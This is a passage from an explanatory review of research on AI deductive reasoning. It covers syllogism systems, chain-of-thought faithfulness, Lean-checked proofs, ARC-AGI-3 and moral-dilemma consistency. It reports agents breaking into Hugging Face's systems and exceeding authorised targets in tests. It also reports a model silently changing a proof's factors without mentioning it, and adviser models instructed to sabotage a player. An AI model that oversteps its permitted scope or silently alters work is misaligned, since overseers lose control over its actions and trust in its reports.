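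Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in sentences like "all A are B". Each of the three sentences in an argument can be one of four kinds, and the shared class can be positioned in four ways, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible forms. Only 24 of these are valid, even on Aristotle's assumption that every class has members, so a program can look up the answer in a table. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had the much smaller Qwen3 4B turn each sentence into a logical formula and passed the formulas to the theorem prover Prover9. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of open models and prompts vote, and used the solver Z3 only when the vote was three to two.

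| Model | Program that gives the verdict | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Table of 24 forms | 98.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | Prover9 | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Vote of five | Z3, on split votes only | 93.4% | 94.3% |

The first row comes from the official test and the other two from the practice data, so the rows cannot be compared with one another. Within each row, the program helped the small model most. When Qwen3 4B judged its own formulas in place of Prover9, it scored only 79.2%. It was better at translating than at inferring, and its formulas still contained words such as "bird" and "animal" that could mislead it.

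A solver's accuracy depends on how well arguments are translated into formal logic. When Akinfaderin and Diallo relied on Z3 for every argument, accuracy dropped to 74.7%, because the language models mistranslated sentences such as "there are no humans that are not made of glass". The system rejected about 98% of the invalid arguments but accepted only 52% of the valid ones. A mistranslated premise usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid. Muhamad and colleagues had a similar problem with translation between languages. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so "every dog is a canine" became "every dog is a dog" and the conclusion no longer followed. Adding a step that first translated such sentences into English brought the score back to 100%.

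The competition's own measure of content effect also counts any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, whatever they are about. Z3 alone therefore had a content effect of 26 points, although a solver uses only the logical form of an argument. The formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues gives about −0.02 for the same system.

Small tests also produce content effects by chance. The English test had 191 arguments, or about 48 in each of the four groups. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show an effect of about 2.3 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash on its own showed 2.13 points, which is no evidence of bias. The researchers found only four submissions with an effect that chance would not easily explain.

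Muhamad and colleagues present one of Gemini's errors as a case of bias. The argument was that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. Gemini answered "valid", but the official answer was "invalid". Under the task's assumption that its classes have members, the conclusion does follow from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues explain that arguments like this break the official rules for a syllogism, which require each premise to contribute. They also found other official answers that were disputed or plainly wrong, and counted only 4 of their system's 10 errors on the English test as clear mistakes.

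At least nine of the 35 teams scored 100% on the English test. A solver was not essential for a perfect score. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a network on computer-generated syllogisms, with a penalty for treating plausible and implausible ones differently. It got perfect scores in two parts of the competition, including one with twelve languages. Training on logic does not always work so well. The best small model in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), trained on both ordinary sentences and logical notation, scored only 27.8 out of 100. Syllogisms also have only 24 valid forms, so a network can get full marks on them without being able to follow a longer argument.

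### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps in it are the ones that produced the answer. Written reasoning removes most of the content effect, but this doesn't show that the chain of thought is faithful. ProLong already gave reason for doubt, because GPT-5.5 often gave the right verdict and the wrong reason.

One way to check whether a model's answer depends on its written steps is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *Fragile Thoughts* with 13 models and school mathematics problems. They gave each model the first few steps of a correct solution, sometimes with an error inserted, and asked it to finish. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and then gives half of them away. The altered solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini took half of 54 and answered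 27, although it answered 28 when the sum was correct.

A wrong sum lowered accuracy by 18 points on average over 100 problems, but the effect varied widely by model. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. For the small models, the written steps determined the answer, even when they were wrong.

The larger models' resistance is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the false sum in one problem, called it a typo and redid the calculation, so its text gave an honest account of what happened. In the same problem, Mistral Large offered to check the solution for mistakes, then used the right figure without mentioning the wrong one. A model might also ignore a false step because it has worked out the answer without the written steps, which is quite possible for problems this easy. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these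 cases. The researchers also supplied the steps, and a model may treat its own steps differently.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda show in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that models can do useful work without writing any of it down. They asked 13 models to answer arithmetic problems immediately, but placed meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The text was identical for every problem, so it held no information about any of them. Yet it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers, and from 45.8% to 57.0% on sums with several operations. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on the other task, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on multiplication with the added text.

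The theory of transformers allows for filler tokens to help, because extra tokens add parallel computation even when they mean nothing. But this added computation can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from reading the problem, so the model couldn't have worked out anything about the problem there. The gains are small compared with those from real written reasoning.

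How far to trust a chain of thought therefore depends on the problem. A capable model may solve a short problem in a single forward pass and write an explanation that has little to do with how it got the answer. A long deduction requires more computation than one pass allows, so the model has to do part of the reasoning in the tokens it writes, which makes them more informative about how it reached its conclusion.

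### What measurements inside a model add

Comparing a model's answers to matched syllogisms can show that believability changes its verdicts, but not where in the network this happens or whether the effect has the same cause in two models. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) compared three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, changing only the names or the number format, for example "5 dollars" for "$5". All three models went from a right answer to a wrong one in 29% to 45% of problems.

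The researchers then took 60 such failures from each model and tried to repair them. They ran the reworded problem again, but at one layer replaced the activations of the changed words with those from the original problem. If that restores the right answer, the fault passes through that layer. This worked for 43 of the 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Judging by their answers, the three models seemed to have the same weakness, but the researchers could usually trace it to a particular place only in Llama. Even in Llama, the corrections they tried afterwards recovered just 12% of the failures.

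Internal measurements can also reveal information that a model has but doesn't use, as when Jiang and Zhai recovered correct answers from a network that kept outputting "yes". By changing activations, researchers can test whether a pattern affects the output or merely accompanies it. But even if adding a direction to the activations reverses a verdict, that direction may not have produced the original verdict. The strongest evidence combines an intervention with a prediction about the model's behaviour without it. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this by relating the overlap of the two directions to the size of the bias.

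All of this requires access to a model's weights and activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders for their best systems. The syllogism directions come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the repairs from models a quarter that size. For now, only OpenAI and Anthropic could measure whether "valid" and "true" overlap in the same way inside GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

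## Proofs checked by machines and mathematicians

Outsiders can check a proof even though they cannot look inside the best commercial models. If every step is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises, however the model produced the proof. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs for several famous open problems, and these are the best evidence so far that such systems can deduce. The strength of that evidence depends on who or what checked each proof.

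### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every proof in Lean carries a label (programmers call it a type) that states exactly what it proves. The argument about parcel 17 starts from three premises:

- `h1`: every parcel with a red label goes by van
- `h2`: every parcel that goes by van arrives the same day
- `h3`: parcel 17 has a red label

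If `p` stands for parcel 17, the whole proof is `h2 p (h1 p h3)`. Lean checks it from the inside out. `h1` turns a proof that a parcel has a red label into a proof that it goes by van, so `h1 p h3` proves that parcel 17 goes by van. `h2` turns that into a proof that parcel 17 arrives the same day, which matches the theorem, so Lean accepts it. If someone skips a step and writes `h2 p h3`, Lean rejects it because `h2` requires a proof that the parcel goes by van, and `h3` only proves that it has a red label.

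People and models usually write short commands, called tactics, that generate these expressions. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the result, so a bad tactic can waste time but can't make an invalid proof pass. The kernel checks the proof the same way whether a professor, a language model or a random search produced it.

Proof checking has a few loopholes. Users can write the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add their own axioms, but both are easy to detect. The checker itself may also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made an invalid proof of the theorem appear as checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

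The usual protection against errors in a proof checker is to run several checkers written by different people. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when agents running its model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two outside checkers accepted it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude's contribution was writing one out in full detail.

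### What people still have to check

A checker confirms that a proof matches the formal statement, but the formal statement may differ from what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Suppose the delivery firm wants to prove that no parcel is late and writes this as "the promised hour minus the arrival hour is never below zero". If the hours are natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof of this for every parcel, including one that arrives three days late.

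The checks on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, show how much work it takes to rule out such mistakes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had developed with Claude and which runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

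Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. In the most difficult deductions, Claude therefore did more than rewrite Alpöge's ideas in another notation.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0$ whenever $x \geq -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x = 0$ this product is −1 and the expression is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code compiled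 might have concluded that the original argument was right.

The paper also argues that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical language into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result concerns all possible texts and does not prevent people from checking a particular statement, especially a short one that uses standard definitions.

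### Competition problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six new problems that require written proofs. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded its proofs for the company. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score from the Olympiad's own coordinators. Each model solved five of six problems.

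Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. According to a 2025 post on the Lean community's forum, OpenAI's model used no tools, including Lean. No program filtered out its bad steps, so the valid arguments came from the model itself. However, five problems are a small sample, and Olympiad problems often require techniques that appear in thousands of published solutions.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Millennium problems

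In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of those attempted.

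Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements as a whole matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. But they report that a result about Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. An error in either could undermine the proof even if all its own steps are valid.

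One Lean-checked result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which makes a misstatement unlikely. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this result, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November confirmed it by a different route.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland on OpenAI's claim that single agents solved these problems from single prompts. He would treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt concerns how the model found the proofs, and OpenAI's account of that could be wrong even if the Lean proofs are correct.

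OpenAI's most famous claim came a month earlier, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a version in Lean. The work took 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

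The Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported in November. Before the institute awards a prize, a proof must have been in print for two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows. A paper by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claims a breakdown without one, but nobody could fully check it in late November because they had not released a file of numerical data.

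Mathematicians told NPR that they believed OpenAI's proof was technically correct but had learned little from the 166-page manuscript (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Bastounis and colleagues then found that the manuscript and the Lean code differ. In one lemma, the manuscript bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves a weaker result. They say the Lean code therefore can't confirm that the manuscript is correct, but they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

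In October, OpenAI announced another Millennium result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. This is half of the official problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists spent about two weeks checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They said they were satisfied but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released. Outsiders can therefore check that a formal statement matches a problem without understanding why the theorem is true.

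### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

Published breakthroughs are a selection of a model's successes, so researchers need a fixed set of problems and a count of the failures to learn how often models write valid proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which a program checks each proof. The problems use bare logical symbols or equations, so knowledge of mathematics gives no advantage, and they are at most a few pages long.

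Here is a small proof of the kind ProofGrid uses, put into English. The first premise is that if parcel 17 goes by van, it arrives today. The second is that the parcel doesn't arrive today.

1. Suppose parcel 17 goes by van.
2. Then it arrives today, by the first premise.
3. That contradicts the second premise.
4. So parcel 17 does not go by van.

In ProofGrid's writing tasks, a model has to produce such a proof from the premises and the conclusion. In the checking tasks, it has to judge a proof it is given. In proof masking, it has to restore hidden parts of a proof, and in gap-filling, it has to supply steps that were removed.

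In a writing task in simple propositional logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. In a harder writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%, although o4-mini scored 99.5% on the AIME, a school mathematics competition that marks only final answers. On part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini scored about 22%, slightly more than the average team of human mathematicians (about 19%). No model could solve ProofGrid's most difficult tasks. The models named here date from 2025, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou report rapid progress over the period they studied, from late 2024 to April 2026.

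Their checker ignores small notation errors and finds the first real error in each proof. It showed that the best models often had a good overall plan for a proof but spoiled it with a bad step. In the gap-filling tasks, many models were also too confident in their answers, so users can't safely trust an answer just because the model is confident in it.

Models often wrote proof steps that they rejected when shown them alone. For example, a model might write in the middle of a proof that because parcel 17 does not go by van, it does not arrive today. That doesn't follow from the first premise, since a bicycle could bring it today. Asked about this inference alone, the model may correctly answer that it is invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability, and their Epistemic Stability Index measures how well a model's proofs agree with its separate judgements about what follows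 from what. Even top models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well.

If a model wrote 40 invalid steps and rejected 30 of them when it saw them alone, three quarters of its errors would contradict its own judgement. This would seem to be a failure of performance rather than competence, because the model can recognise those errors outside the proof. The comparison is only informative if the model also accepts valid steps when it sees them alone. A model that rejects most inferences would also reject most of its own errors, much as several models in the ProLong test drifted towards "unprovable".

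### Invented theorems

In research mathematics, unlike in bare logic, a model can cite published theorems as well as use the premises it is given, so it can also cite theorems that don't exist. *Where Deduction Breaks Down* (2026) introduced Millennium-Bench, a set of research-level problems from nine areas of mathematics. Five frontier models, which the abstract does not name, made 100 attempts at each problem. No model succeeded in more than 24% of single attempts or solved more than 39% of problems within three attempts.

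If every problem had the same 24% chance of success at each attempt, three independent attempts would solve about 56% of them ($1 - 0.76^3$). The actual share was lower, which means that successes were concentrated on certain problems, so repeated attempts help less on the others than the average suggests.

Experts who examined the failures found two common faults. Models cited invented theorems, with authors' names and theorem numbers, or devised a theory that did not apply and reasoned coherently within it. The paper describes the results as valid arguments from false premises, so they are unsound and prove nothing about the problem. Lean would reject an invented theorem immediately, because a proof can cite only theorems that are in the library or that its author also proves.

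Scores on research-level proofs depend heavily on the problems and the grading method. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5%, on the 200 graduate-level problems of *FormalProofBench* (2026), which gave models up to 40 turns to produce a proof that Lean accepted. GPT-5.6-Pro solved 68% of the 300 tasks in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which were drawn from recent computer science papers. An automatic grader marked those proofs and agreed with human experts a little over 90% of the time, so some of the proofs it accepted may be wrong. *TCS-BENCH* takes the results as a sign that current architectures face fundamental limits on long arguments. Scores from five systems can't establish that, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only weeks later.

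### Letting a model propose and a program decide

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and separate programs, called critics, test it. If a critic finds a fault, the system sends a description of it back to the model, which tries again. The system outputs a plan only after every critic has approved it. The SemEval systems that used a solver to judge syllogisms also relied on a program for the final decision, but their models only had to translate the syllogisms.

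With this arrangement, GPT-4 produced correct plans for stacking blocks about 82% of the time within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the same problems with unrelated words, the rate fell to about 10%. The critics worked equally well on both versions, but GPT-4 generated few good plans for them to approve in the disguised one.

*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, as a combination of reinforcement learning and formal verification. A network proposes steps in Lean and learns from each proof that Lean accepts. Training therefore rewards whole valid proofs and not just right answers. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language.

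Kambhampati argues that language models supply plausible ideas and the critics do the reasoning. If deduction means drawing conclusions by valid inference, a system that releases only checked proofs does deduce. But the critics alone would prove nothing. A random generator attached to Lean would be just as trustworthy, but it would never finish a proof with 29,511 theorems. The model has to be very good at picking steps worth trying. The Olympiad results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only guess, because OpenAI's model had no critic to correct it.

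The guarantee covers only what someone has stated formally. The delivery firm could check a proposed schedule against the rule that every urgent parcel arrives by noon, but it could not check in the same way that the schedule won't annoy its regular customers. That would take another fallible judgement, perhaps from another language model. A program also cannot account for the flood if nobody has entered it. When only part of a problem is stated formally, a checker can still remove one class of errors, but a user who sees that the schedule passed may trust the remaining judgements too much.

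### Enormous proofs and failures on simple chains

In ProLong, GPT-5.5 was right only 67% of the time on chains 20 steps deep, though each step was trivial. A few months later, AI systems had produced proofs millions of lines long. This is partly because they were different systems. OpenAI described the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.5.

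The conditions were also very different. A ProLong query allowed one attempt without feedback, in which GPT-5.5 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average. An agent working in Lean learns at once whether a step is valid and can try again. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem has 29,511 theorems. A model that gets each theorem right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work would have practically no chance of getting that many right in a row. A model that succeeds in only 30% of attempts, but can make up to 40 attempts at each theorem and keeps only those that Lean accepts, would have about a 98% chance. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which Millennium-Bench gives reason to doubt, but it shows that a checker can contribute much more than a small gain in accuracy.

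Mathematicians also count successes and not failed attempts, because one valid proof settles a problem for good. Nobody discounts the 372 problems in OpenAI's release because roughly 3,600 others are missing from it. ProLong, by contrast, counted every failure. Half of its queries were also unprovable, and a proof checker helps less with those because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

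Anyone could give a model a checker for problems like ProLong's, or solve them outright with a Prolog interpreter, but most chatbot users do neither. An employee who pastes in an access policy and asks whether Alice may use the HR portal gets a single answer that no program has checked. ProLong is therefore a better guide to that answer's reliability than the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

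## Decisions in unfamiliar tasks and reworded choices

A proof starts with given premises and a statement to prove, but someone making a decision often has to find the relevant facts first, and sometimes has to work out what to aim for. Researchers test whether AI systems can do this by giving them games without instructions. They also change the wording of a choice, or the advice that comes with it, to see whether the system's decision changes.

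### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests and competitions, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key and see a blue block move, then find that the block can't enter red cells and that the level ends when it covers a white outline. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge learned from text is of little direct use.

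Playing well takes both induction and deduction. The player guesses a rule from a few observations, works out where a series of moves would lead if the rule is right, and drops the rule when what happens in the game contradicts it.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person might therefore not finish a typical game, although six or more people solved many of the games.

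The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. If a fairly typical successful person needed $h$ actions for a level and the model needed $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$, with a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and the run ends when the model has used five times as many as the person. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished the first level of every such game as efficiently as people, and nothing else, would score about 6.7%.

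At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the foundation's private games, at 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These models must have failed most first levels or used several times as many actions as people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had written in March that AI systems showed only a limited ability to cope with new domains, but by September this was no longer true for games of this kind.

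### One model in two harnesses

The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The standard one kept only the notes Astra selected. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's internal reasoning and compressed the history when it got too long. OpenAI had argued for preserving reasoning and compressing history in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

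Memory mattered more than thinking longer about each move. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. These figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but that headline goes too far, because the model also improved a great deal. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. If OpenAI's tripling with a similar kind of memory started from Sol's 7.8%, the older model reached only about 23%, far below Astra's 96.7%.

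A harness can also contain part of the solution. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on a different game. The foundation concluded that scores from a harness built for these games mostly reflect its designers' ingenuity. The Provider Adapter differs because keeping earlier reasoning is useful in almost any long task and gives the model no information about the games.

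The ability to solve these games therefore depends on both the model and its harness. If a firm runs the same model in software that discards its reasoning after each step, the model may make much worse decisions than its published score suggests.

Practice may explain some of the rise since March. The private games are new to the models, but a company could generate many similar games and train on them. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours in one of those puzzles by the test's own numbering, which nobody had given it. No such evidence has come out about Astra. Even a model that learned everything on the spot would have done so in a game where mistakes only wasted moves and a designer had made sure that a solution existed.

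### The right skill and the wrong goal

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to infer the goal from the game. Other systems learn a goal in training, and it may turn out to be the wrong one when conditions change. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The best-known demonstration, in Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles.

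The character starts at the left, and in the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The network that controlled the character earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in other places after training, the network still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

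Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not teach the network to prefer one goal over the other. BERT had a similar problem with the SimpleLogic puzzles, where counting the rules worked nearly as well as following them. But a wrong goal can do more damage than a lost skill. This network travelled efficiently to the wrong place, whereas one that had lost the ability to jump would have stopped at the first obstacle.

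More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the network missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that a little variation could be enough, because a network trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. To add this variation, someone must first realise that the coin's position might matter.

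Evidence about language-model agents is less direct. OpenAI built a test after a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. In the test, an agent gets a difficult or impossible task with an authorised target, and OpenAI records whether it goes beyond that target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the commercial product's safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

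This could have the same cause as the CoinRun result. If a model's training tasks could nearly always be finished within the rules, then "finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" would have earned the same reward, but they would lead to different behavior on a task that can't be finished within the rules. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the result this way, and an agent might also overstep because it misread the limit. Langosco and colleagues could determine the cause by retraining their network with the coin elsewhere, but outsiders can't retrain GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's zero is also a single result from its own developer, on a test written in response to one known failure.

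### The same choice in different words

Rewording can change a model's answer to a logic problem and its advice about what to do. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' responses. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral views of language models were untenable.

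Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists have documented it in people since the early 1990s. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *PNAS* that language models showed it more strongly than people did. They also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice.

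Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action*, with 218 dilemmas and 13 models. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A driver who wants the deer put down should answer "yes" and then "no", and one who doesn't should answer the reverse. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

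The table shows results for seven of the models, which had to answer without written reasoning. The first row shows the expected result of tossing a coin for each answer.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
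| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

When the choice was reworded, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o-mini favoured the same outcome only about half the time, as random answers would. Qwen3.5-27B and Grok 4.3, both from 2026, were less consistent than GPT-4o, from 2024. Within three families of open models, the larger model was less likely than the smaller one to answer "no" both times.

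These rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting verdicts when it played five different moral philosophers. Eight of the models answered "no" to both an average of 30% of the time on the selected dilemmas and about 12% of the time on a sample of the rest. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so the comparison with humans still rests on the 2025 study, which used just 13 pairs of dilemmas.

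The design also fails to distinguish a habit of saying "no" from a preference for inaction, because "no" always means doing nothing. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

Someone could also defend answering "no" twice on principle. The two versions have the same outcomes but involve different acts, and someone might hold that ordering a killing and overruling a friend both need a stronger reason than standing by. But the models' answers don't look principled, because small changes in procedure changed them a lot. When eight of the models reasoned in writing before answering, their average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%. When they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, the rate rose to 40%. When they were asked to imagine the reversed situation after a tentative answer, it rose to 57%.

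Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers before reasoning tends to say "no" and then find reasons for it. When the models reasoned first, the share of double "yes" answers also rose, from 6% to 14%, so reasoning first did not simply remove the bias. The models favoured the same outcome in 72% of the dilemmas, up from 64%.

### Good players who take bad advice

People and programs often use advice from others to make decisions, and some of that advice is wrong or dishonest. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues studied this in *Under the Influence* (2026) using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable.

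One language model played ten such puzzles while another gave it advice. The adviser knew the best solution, and the researchers told it either to help the player or to make it fail. They measured vigilance, which is 1 if a player always follows good advice and resists bad advice, and −1 if it always does the opposite. They left out games in which they could not show that the advice had made a difference.

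| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance without a warning | Vigilance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

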